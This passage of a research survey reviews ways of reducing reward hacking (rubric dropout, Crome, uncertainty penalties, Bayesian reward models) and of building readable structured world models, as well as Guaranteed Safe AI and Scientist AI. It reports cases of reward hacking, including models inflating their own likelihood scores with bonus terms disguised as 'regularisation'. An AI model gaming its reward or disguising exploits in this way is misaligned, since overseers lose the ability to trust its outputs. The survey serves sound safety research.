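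This is strong evidence that rubrics can be hacked, but the size of the harm is less certain because the researchers ran each training setup only once and every judge was a language model. The checkers agree with human experts about individual rubric items roughly as well as the experts agree with one another, but that doesn't tell us whether experts would share the judges' overall preference for the original model.

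*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found the same rise and fall over 600 training steps in models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini was again the training judge, and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 provided the gold score on different sets of questions. For the largest model on medical questions, the gold score peaked at 31% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. A training judge that was always too generous by the same amount would not produce this pattern.

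They then tried leaving out a random part of each rubric at every step, so the language model couldn't rely on any single item. The table gives the gold scores for the largest model.

| Share of rubric left out | Medical: peak | Medical: average, steps 400–600 | Science: peak | Science: average, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
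| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

The change slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. On science questions, the gold score still fell by more than 16 points from its peak in both runs that left items out, compared with 21.5 points in the run that used the full rubric. Rubrics often repeat a requirement in different words, which weakens the method. If two items cover the same requirement and each independently has a 50% chance of being left out, both are missing only 25% of the time. Yang and colleagues improved the results further by leaving out similar items together. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing faulty rubrics before training.

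The results from Mahmoud's team and Yang's show that using a better judge with the same rubric helped a great deal. But neither team trained against an ordinary Bradley–Terry model for comparison, so the results don't show whether a rubric is harder to exploit than a single score.

### Training pairs that change one quality

A developer can also leave the reward model as a black box and put the structure into its training data. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh et al., 2025) assumes that some features of an answer, such as accuracy, cause it to be good, while others, such as length, merely tend to accompany good answers. Its method, Crome, uses a language model to list the qualities that matter for a question, then rewrite an answer to improve or worsen one of them while changing as little else as possible. The reward model learns to prefer the better version.

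A rewrite that improves clarity may also make the answer longer, so the reward model could still learn to reward length. To counter this, Crome attaches pairs of answers to an unrelated question and labels them as ties. An explanation of photosynthesis and a longer, clearer one are equally useless to someone who asked for a pasta recipe. For each tie, training adds the penalty

−½[log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)],

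where Δ is the difference between the two scores and σ(Δ) is the Bradley–Terry probability for that difference. The penalty is smallest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2.

On RewardBench, a 9-billion-parameter Crome reward model was right on 88% of pairs, compared with 81% for a standard model of the same size. In a test with some optimisation, each reward model chose the answer it scored highest from up to 32 for each of 2,985 prompts, and GPT-4 compared the chosen answers.

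| Answers to choose from | Crome's choice better | Standard model's choice better | Tie | Crome's share of wins, without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28% | 14% | 58% | 67% |
| 8 | 34% | 17% | 48% | 67% |
| 16 | 40% | 21% | 40% | 66% |
| 32 | 45% | 22% | 33% | 67% |

Srivastava and colleagues emphasise that Crome stays ahead as the number of answers grows. It wins two thirds of the decided comparisons throughout, and its lead widens only because ties become rarer. This shows that Crome picks better answers, but not that its advantage increases with optimisation. Choosing the best of 32 answers is also fairly light optimisation, with a KL divergence of 2.5, and they report no results from reinforcement learning. The method depends on a language model to list the right qualities and change them one at a time.

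### Penalising uncertain scores

A reward model could also report how sure it is, so that training avoids answers whose high scores may be mistakes. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) gives each answer a distribution of possible rewards and subtracts a multiple of its uncertainty from the reward during reinforcement learning. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives a cautious reward of this kind,

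−c log E[e^(−r/c)],

where the average runs over the possible rewards r, and a smaller c means more caution. If the rewards follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², this equals μ − σ²/(2c). Take c = 1. An answer with mean 5 and standard deviation 3 then gets 0.5, and one with mean 4 and standard deviation 1 gets 3.5, so training favours the second answer despite its lower mean.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies a related penalty to unfamiliar answers in best-of-n sampling. In one example, a long, wrong answer to a maths question scored higher than 99.8% of answers, and the penalty flagged it. But the answer probably looked unfamiliar because it didn't follow the required format, so the penalty might have missed a wrong answer that did.

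*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) builds a Bayesian model of the reward, r = Σ θ_k φ_k, where θ_k is the strength of latent factor k in an answer and φ_k is the factor's weight across all answers. Both are non-negative, and their priors push most of them close to zero. Human preferences then follow the Bradley–Terry formula. This design is meant to keep a few useful factors and give almost no weight to accidental ones, such as length. On a static test that pairs good answers with longer, better-formatted bad ones, the correlation between length and score was 0.12, compared with 0.49 for a standard reward model.

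They report that in a best-of-n experiment, the standard model's choices got worse, as scored by a gold model, as optimisation increased, while the Bayesian model's did not. They also used the Bayesian model to train a language model with 8 billion parameters on 20,000 prompts. GPT-4.1 preferred the trained model's answers 50% of the time and the original's 22%. Two human experts compared 50 pairs and on average preferred the trained model in 51% and the original in 31%, but one was nearly evenly split, at 52% to 42%.

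The human judgements are valuable because most of this research has none. However, they compare the trained model with the untrained one, and training against a standard reward model might also have helped. Duan and colleagues do compare several reward models on eight standard tests of ability. Almost all the net gain over the original model came from two tests, reading comprehension and trivia, and scores on three of the others fell.

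### Did readable scores help people find faults?

The evidence is mostly individual cases. These projects did not compare people who could read the parts of a reward with people who saw only the total.

Readability clearly helped in some cases. One reward in *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gave three points if a model's reasoning had at least three lines, whether or not the answer was correct. Anyone reading that rule can guess that a model might add empty lines, so the researchers checked for padding. The trained model wrote about six lines on average. Its correct answers had more lines than its wrong ones, and more of those lines contained arithmetic, so simple padding did not explain the length. The researchers note that this doesn't rule out subtler hacks.

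Mahmoud and colleagues likewise had to read the rubrics to find that most of the weight was on criteria that rewarded adding content. But the rubric score was rising, so they noticed the problem only because judges without a rubric disliked the results.

Readable formulas can also hide faults in their inputs. *CoRe* (2026) describes a system that rewrites search queries for a video service. Its reward was an explicit formula that compared relevance scores for videos people had clicked with scores for videos they hadn't. The system learned to add phrases covering several things the user might have meant. This raised the reward slightly because the relevance model, a separate network, gave higher scores to queries that shared more words with a video. The formula also ignored everything past a length limit, so overlong queries still earned a good reward. Neither problem showed up in the developers'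 reward-based measures.

Looking inside the network may also mislead people. *reward-lens* (2026) directly changed the internal components of two reward models in practical use and found that the size of a component's contribution to the score did not predict how much the score depended on it. The largest contributions can look like the reasons for a score because a reward model's final layer multiplies each internal feature by a weight and adds up the results.

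## Could structured models replace black-box learners in advanced AI?

Most of the structured rewards in these experiments still relied on a neural network to judge the answers. A more ambitious idea is to store advanced AI systems' knowledge of the world in structured models, which people could read and check before relying on them. This looked impractical for a long time because people had to write such models by hand and computers were slow to fit them.

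### Why structured models stayed small

In the 1980s, companies built expert systems, in which programmers wrote down a specialist's knowledge as definitions and rules. The Cyc project tried to do the same for common sense. But even a rule as simple as "tyres are black" needs exceptions for muddy tyres and toy ones. During the 1990s, methods that learned numerical weights from data overtook hand-written rules in computer vision and language processing.

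A second problem with probability models was the amount of computation needed to find the posterior. An analyst has to add up the prior times the likelihood over every setting of the parameters, and 20 parameters with only ten possible values each have 10²⁰ settings. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) avoids the full sum by taking a long random walk through the settings, designed to spend time in each region in proportion to its posterior probability. Probabilistic programming languages such as Stan and PyMC automate the walk, so the analyst only has to write a short probabilistic program describing how the data arise, and the software fits it.

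Even so, Dürr (2026) points out in *AutoStan* that analysts have to "babysit" the fitting. They start several sampling runs from different points, check that they agree, and often rewrite the model if they don't. An earlier system, the Automatic Statistician, could choose models of time series by adding and multiplying standard patterns, but experts first had to pick the patterns and design the search.

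### A language model as the statistician

Li, Fox and Goodman (2024), in *Automated Statistical Model Discovery with Language Models*, handed the writing to GPT-4. Their system, BoxLM, repeats four steps:

1. GPT-4 receives the data as a plot or a table, a description of what the columns mean, and the best programs so far. It states some hypotheses about the data and writes several new programs in PyMC.
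2. PyMC fits each program, usually by MCMC.
3. The system scores each program, for example by leave-one-out cross-validation, and calculates the average and spread of the data it predicts.
4. A second call to GPT-4 compares these predictions with the real data and writes a criticism in English, which goes into the next round's prompt with the best programs.

The researchers compared BoxLM's programs with ones written by human experts for four data sets. They also used simulated versions of each data set, with and without the descriptions, partly because GPT-4 might have seen the real data in training. BoxLM's programs did about as well as the experts' or better in nine of the 12 comparisons.

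Two of the three failures involved counts of peregrine falcons in the French Jura from 1964 to 2003. When told what the numbers represented, GPT-4 chose logistic growth, a textbook model in which a population rises and then levels off. This model can't reproduce the real population's initial fall, and it scored 31 log units worse than the expert's program. That means the expert's program gave each held-out count about twice the probability on average.

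On the simulated falcon counts, removing the description cut the deficit from 49 log units to 6, because GPT-4 fitted a quartic polynomial instead. This is awkward for anyone hoping to get structured models this way, because the curve that fitted well doesn't represent births, deaths or anything else about falcons. A quartic also eventually rises or falls without limit outside the years it was fitted to.

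In a separate test on six time series, BoxLM could only combine standard patterns, as the Automatic Statistician does. It matched that system, but a neural network called N-BEATS had a lower error on four of the six series. On monthly beer sales, the network's average error was 0.02, against 0.07 for the better version of BoxLM. BoxLM's largest advantage was on airline passengers, where its error was 0.07 and the network's was 0.22.

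### The right predictions from the wrong rabbits

Li and colleagues also simulated rabbits, b, and the cats that eat them, c, with the equations

db/dt = αb − βbc and dc/dt = −γc + δbc^0.95.

These are the standard Lotka–Volterra equations for predators and prey, except that the standard version has c where this one has c^0.95. They gave GPT-4 the standard version and the data it failed to fit. One of the programs it wrote was

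db/dt = αb(1 − b/κ) − βbc/(1 + ψb) and dc/dt = −γc + δbc − εc².

Here κ limits how many rabbits the land can support, and ψ limits how many each cat can eat. BoxLM's programs predicted test data better than both the standard equations and a neural network that learned the rates of change directly. But the simulated world limited neither the rabbits' food nor the cats' appetites. The extra terms are ecologically sensible, but together they happen to imitate a small change elsewhere, so an ecologist would be mistaken to read κ as a fact about the land.

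A language model helping to build a structured model can supply parts that sound right and predict well but don't exist in the system being modelled. Human modellers do this too, but a language model can do it much faster, and its extensive knowledge of textbook mechanisms makes the results more convincing.

### Agents that revise their own models

Later systems need less supervision. Dürr gave a coding agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a 56-line instruction file and let it edit a Stan program repeatedly. After each edit, a script fitted the program and reported how well the program predicted hidden test data, along with any signs that the random walks had gone wrong. The agent then kept or undid the edit.

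One data set came from a wavy curve with noise that varied along its length, and about 6% of the 500 training points were extreme outliers. The score below is the average negative log probability of the test points, so lower is better.

| Edit | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Straight line, normal noise | 2.159 |
| 1 | Cubic curve, noise that allows for outliers | 1.318 |
| 2 | Sine wave in place of the cubic | 1.306 |
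| 5 | Noise that varies along the curve | 1.285 |
| 9 | Outliers as a separate group | 1.233 |
| 11 | More flexible variation in the noise | 1.226 |

The ninth model correctly estimated that about 6% of points were outliers. When the agent tried to estimate the outliers' spread, different random walks labelled the groups differently, as can happen with the two makes of drawing pin. The agent looked at the data and fixed the spread at 10, which solved the problem.

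TabPFN, the network trained on simulated tables, scored 1.25 on the same data. Dürr counts this as a slight win for the agent but acknowledges that the agent, unlike TabPFN, had used the test score to choose among its models. On another data set the agent's model scored slightly better than the true process, and on a third the agent added a bend to a straight-line relationship because this improved the test score. On a smaller version of the wavy data, the agent and TabPFN tied. It is still impressive that a readable model written without human help came so close to a strong black-box learner, though on data with a single input.

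Other work focuses on controlling what the language model writes. *RefineStat* (2025) reports that language models asked directly for probabilistic programs often write flawed ones. Its system restricts them to valid distributions and makes them replace parts of a program that fail standard checks on the fit. *A Probabilistic Framework for LLM-Based Model Discovery* (2026) treats the search for a program as an inference problem, in which the system weights, discards and revises many candidate programs.

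### Choosing the next experiment

More observations often can't settle which structure is right, but a new experiment may. Murphy (2026), in *Model Discovery Agent*, therefore uses a language model only to propose models. A separate program fits them, gives each an approximate posterior probability, and picks the experiment whose result the likely models disagree about most. Suppose two laws for the speed of a chemical reaction agree at low concentrations, but one levels off at high concentrations and the other keeps rising. The program would choose to test a high concentration. If the best model predicts badly, the language model receives the errors and proposes new models.

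Murphy tested the system on simulations of chemical reactions, diabetic patients and neurons. For the black-box comparison, the same language model predicted each outcome directly from all the earlier experiments. Murphy's system predicted better after the same number of experiments, even when the black box received the experiments the system had chosen. The two approaches used different amounts of computing, so the result shows that explicit models made better use of data, but not that they needed less computing.

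The structures it found were of mixed quality. After 15 experiments on one simple reaction, the system had found exactly the right law. For a more complicated reaction, it found the right law multiplied by three factors that didn't belong. For a third, it chose a law that levels off, although the true one never does. A rival method that searched for formulas predicted that reaction better. The chemistry comparison covers only 115 of 171 attempted runs, because one version of the rival method didn't produce usable results on the others.

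Inference is also still slow. In the neuron tests, channels in the cell opened and closed at random, which affected the voltage, so the system had to simulate many possible histories for each parameter setting. With 128 settings and 128 histories for each, that comes to 16,384 simulations per experiment for each candidate model. A faster approximation that ignored the randomness raised the error on one neuron from 0.38 to 7.41. Murphy says that fitting takes most of the system's time and calls to the language model only a small part.

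### Video games written as rules

AI systems that plan need a world model, which predicts what will happen after each possible action. In *PoE-World*, Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025) combined hundreds of short Python programs, written by a language model, into world models for two Atari games. One program might encode the rule that a player who touches a skull dies, and another that pressing left on a platform moves the player left at a certain speed.

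Each program i gives probabilities pᵢ to the possible next states of an object, and the combined prediction is proportional to

∏ pᵢ(next state | history)^θᵢ.

The system sets the weights θᵢ by fitting the predictions to observed play. Suppose one program with weight 1 gives an object an 80% chance of moving left and a 20% chance of moving right, while a faulty program gives 30% and 70%. The combined chance of moving left is 63% if the faulty program also has weight 1, but 79% if its weight is 0.1. The system deletes programs whose weights fall very low, so it can remove one bad rule without rewriting the rest.

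Piriyakulkij and colleagues gave this system a demonstration lasting less than a minute for each game and up to 3,000 steps of practice. They also tested PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, as the neural baseline, and WorldCoder, which writes the whole world model as one program. The altered version of Pong has three balls and three opponents, and the altered version of Montezuma's Revenge rearranges the level.

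| Method | Steps of practice | Pong | Altered Pong | Montezuma's Revenge | Altered Montezuma's Revenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WorldCoder | Up to 3,000 | −17.0 | −19.0 | 0 | 0 |
| PoE-World | Up to 3,000 | −12.3 | −13.7 | 100 | 100 |
| PPO | 100,000 | −21.0 | −18.7 | 0 | 0 |
| PPO | 20 million | 17.0 | 1.3 | 0 | 0 |

PoE-World lost every version of Pong, but by fewer points than the other methods given little practice. PPO needed over a million steps to overtake it, and then won easily. In Montezuma's Revenge, only PoE-World reached the key that earns the first points.

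The Montezuma result is less decisive than it looks. PoE-World's planner had information about what earned points, whereas PPO had nothing to learn from until it happened to reach the key. The planner also succeeded in only 5 of 9 attempts in a further test on the original level. The programs worked from a list of objects supplied by separate software rather than from the screen image. The researchers had to repair this input by hand for each game, which limited them to two games.

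The researchers also let PPO practise inside the Pong world model before playing the real game. It then needed about 200,000 real steps, instead of a million, to beat random play. This is a useful way to combine the two kinds of model, but the finished player is a neural network, and no one can tell how it will play by reading the rules it practised on.

### Programs for human and animal choices

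Psychologists have begun using the same approach to explain behaviour. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) describes CogFunSearch, a system by Castro and others in which a language model repeatedly changes short programs that predict people's or animals' choices. The search favours programs that give the observed choices a higher likelihood. In another system, GeCCo, a language model turns a description of the task directly into a model of how people perform it.

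The paper says that neural networks predict behaviour in complex tasks very well but contribute little to theories of it. Researchers have tried to make the networks easier to interpret by using very few units or by building in known psychological mechanisms. According to the paper, these designs fix much of the structure in advance, which makes new mechanisms harder to find. The paper's system adds evaluation steps that human modellers normally carry out, because a program can score well on likelihood without being a plausible account of thinking.

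### Guaranteed Safe AI and Scientist AI

Two proposals would make the safety of advanced AI depend on models of this kind. In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a framework called Guaranteed Safe AI, which has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect the world. A specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then has to prove something like

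P(unacceptable effect | world model, AI system) ≤ ε,

where ε is a small probability that people have agreed to accept.

The AI system and the software that searches for a proof can both remain neural networks, because a short conventional program can check the proof. People need to be able to read the world model and the specification, because the guarantee is only as good as those two. If a world model of a chemical plant omits a valve, a valid proof about the model may not apply to the real plant.

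In 2025, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed Scientist AI, a system that would explain observations and answer questions rather than pursue goals. One part would generate hypotheses about how the world works, and another would answer questions by averaging the hypotheses' predictions, weighted by each hypothesis's posterior probability.

Suppose one hypothesis has a probability of 90% and implies that a new chemical has a 1% chance of poisoning a river, while another has a probability of 10% and implies a 50% chance. The weighted average is 5.9%, so someone who refused any risk above 2% would reject the chemical, even though it is fairly safe under the leading hypothesis.

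People could read individual hypotheses if the system stated them in words, formulas or programs. But there would be far too many to add up, so a neural network would have to estimate the answer directly, much as TabPFN does for tables. That network would stay in use after training, and its answer might not match the hypotheses people had read. In BoxLM, by contrast, GPT-4 writes a program, which then makes predictions without GPT-4.

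Dalrymple's framework also underlies Safeguarded AI, a programme run by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop Scientist AI. *Likelihood Hacking in Probabilistic Program Synthesis* (Karwowski, Kaddar and colleagues, 2026), which received funding from Safeguarded AI, studies one thing that either proposal would need, a safe language for an AI system to write its theories in. The paper reports that work related to Scientist AI continues at LawZero.

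### Programs that cheat on their own score

Karwowski and colleagues trained a language model with 4 billion parameters to write PyMC programs explaining three coin tosses. The reward was the log of the marginal likelihood, as reported by the program itself. A probability can't exceed one, so its log should never be above zero. Within a few training steps, some programs were reporting scores between 7 and 20.

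PyMC lets a modeller add any number to a program's log score, which has legitimate uses. A program that models three fair coin flips gives each of the eight possible sequences a probability of 1/8, for a log score of −2.08. Adding a bonus of 10 raises the score to 7.92 without changing the program's predictions, but the "probabilities" of the eight sequences then add up to about 22,000 instead of 1. Other programs counted the same data twice or used the answer to set their own parameters.

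The added terms appeared in about 4% of valid programs over the two training runs, while fewer than 1% of programs from untrained models contained any such exploit. Some of the terms had names such as "regularisation", which in statistics ordinarily means discouraging extreme parameter values. Wentworth's warning about labels applies especially here, because a reviewer who skimmed such a program for familiar words would probably have approved it.

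As a remedy, Karwowski and colleagues designed a restricted language with three rules. A program must use each data point exactly once, it can't add arbitrary numbers to its score, and it can't add two probability densities together without rescaling them. They proved that the probabilities in any program that obeys these rules sum (or integrate) to one. A higher expected score therefore means that the program's predictions are closer to the real distribution.

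The restriction seems practical. The researchers built a version for Stan and collected 1,163 existing Stan models from the web, of which 62% needed no changes or only mechanical ones. They estimate that two additions to the language and its use would raise this to about 80%. However, the proof covers only the score, not whether the theory is correct. GPT-4's program for the rabbits could satisfy all three rules and still describe a food limit that didn't exist.

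Checking programs against data and running new experiments like Murphy's both help with errors of this kind, if the language model proposes the right structure at some point. An error in a readable program at least stays in one place, where people can find it more easily than an error spread across a network's weights.

### Too many parts to read

A more basic objection is that a model of the whole world would be too large for anyone to understand. An advanced AI system would need to know what colour tyres are, what counts as rude at dinner, and which trick to try on a difficult inequality. Nobody could write all of that by hand, so the system would have to learn it, and the resulting model might have billions of unnamed parts. That would be too many for anyone to read, even if a neural network would need more.

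WorldCoder's programs for the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge had fewer than 100 lines and let the player fly around the map. PoE-World's programs had over 4,000 lines and represented the platforms and ladders much better, but they correctly predicted the next state of every moving object in only 31% of random frames from the game. At 50 lines a page, 4,000 lines fill 80 pages, which a patient person could read, but programs for a thousand subjects of similar difficulty would fill 80,000 pages.

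People do maintain software of that size, with each person reading a small part. PoE-World suits this way of working because someone can check the rule about skulls without reading the rule about ladders. It is less clear whether people could predict how thousands of rules would interact. A language model could explain the rules or suggest names for unlabelled parts, but people would then have to trust its explanations. Those could be misleading, like the programs that disguised a bonus as regularisation.

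Some people who still hope for readable AI argue that only the method of learning has to be readable. An engineer might know how a system stores beliefs, updates them and chooses actions, without reading every belief. That would be more than anyone knows about how a language model reaches its answers. But the procedure that trained GPT-3 was also simple and well understood, and nobody could work out from it what the finished model would do.

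Other proposals would leave the world model opaque and make only the system's goals readable. People would then have much less to read, but they would still need to be able to find and check the parts of the world model that the goals refer to. For example, a rule against harming people works only if the system can connect the word "people" with the right part of its world model. Guaranteed Safe AI has the same difficulty, since its specification has to use quantities that appear in the world model.

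A third reply, from computer security, is that it is usually far easier to prove software safe if its developers followed strict rules from the start than to prove anything about a program built without them. The restricted Stan is a small example. It guarantees one property of every program in the language, however long the program is and whether or not anyone reads it. For an advanced AI system, people would need to know which properties matter and how to state them, and a rule about harm is much harder to state than one about sums of probabilities.

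### Can readable models keep up?

Developers might not use a large structured model, even one people could read, if black-box learners could do more. The history of expert systems and some of the newer results support this worry. PPO beat PoE-World at Pong after enough training, and N-BEATS beat BoxLM on most of the time series. The structured models did best where data was scarce, as in Murphy's experiments and the first few thousand steps of a game.

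Expert systems are an imperfect guide, though, because their main obstacle was the work of writing rules by hand, which language models have greatly reduced. Li and colleagues used a GPT-4 model from 2023, and Dürr's agent did more with a newer model and a simpler set-up. If this trend continues, better black-box learners will also produce better structured models. The peregrine and rabbit examples suggest that the limit may then be the evidence for a structure, which a more capable language model can't supply without new measurements or experiments.

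Neural networks are harder to replace in perception, where their advantage is largest. PoE-World needs something to turn pixels into objects, and a system with a readable world model would probably still use a neural network to identify them. If the network mistook a skull for a ladder, the system would apply the wrong rules to it.

One could also use a less capable system because people can check it. A hospital or a power company might do this for a particular task. Developers competing to build the most capable general system have much less reason to, unless they agree to do so or a government requires it.
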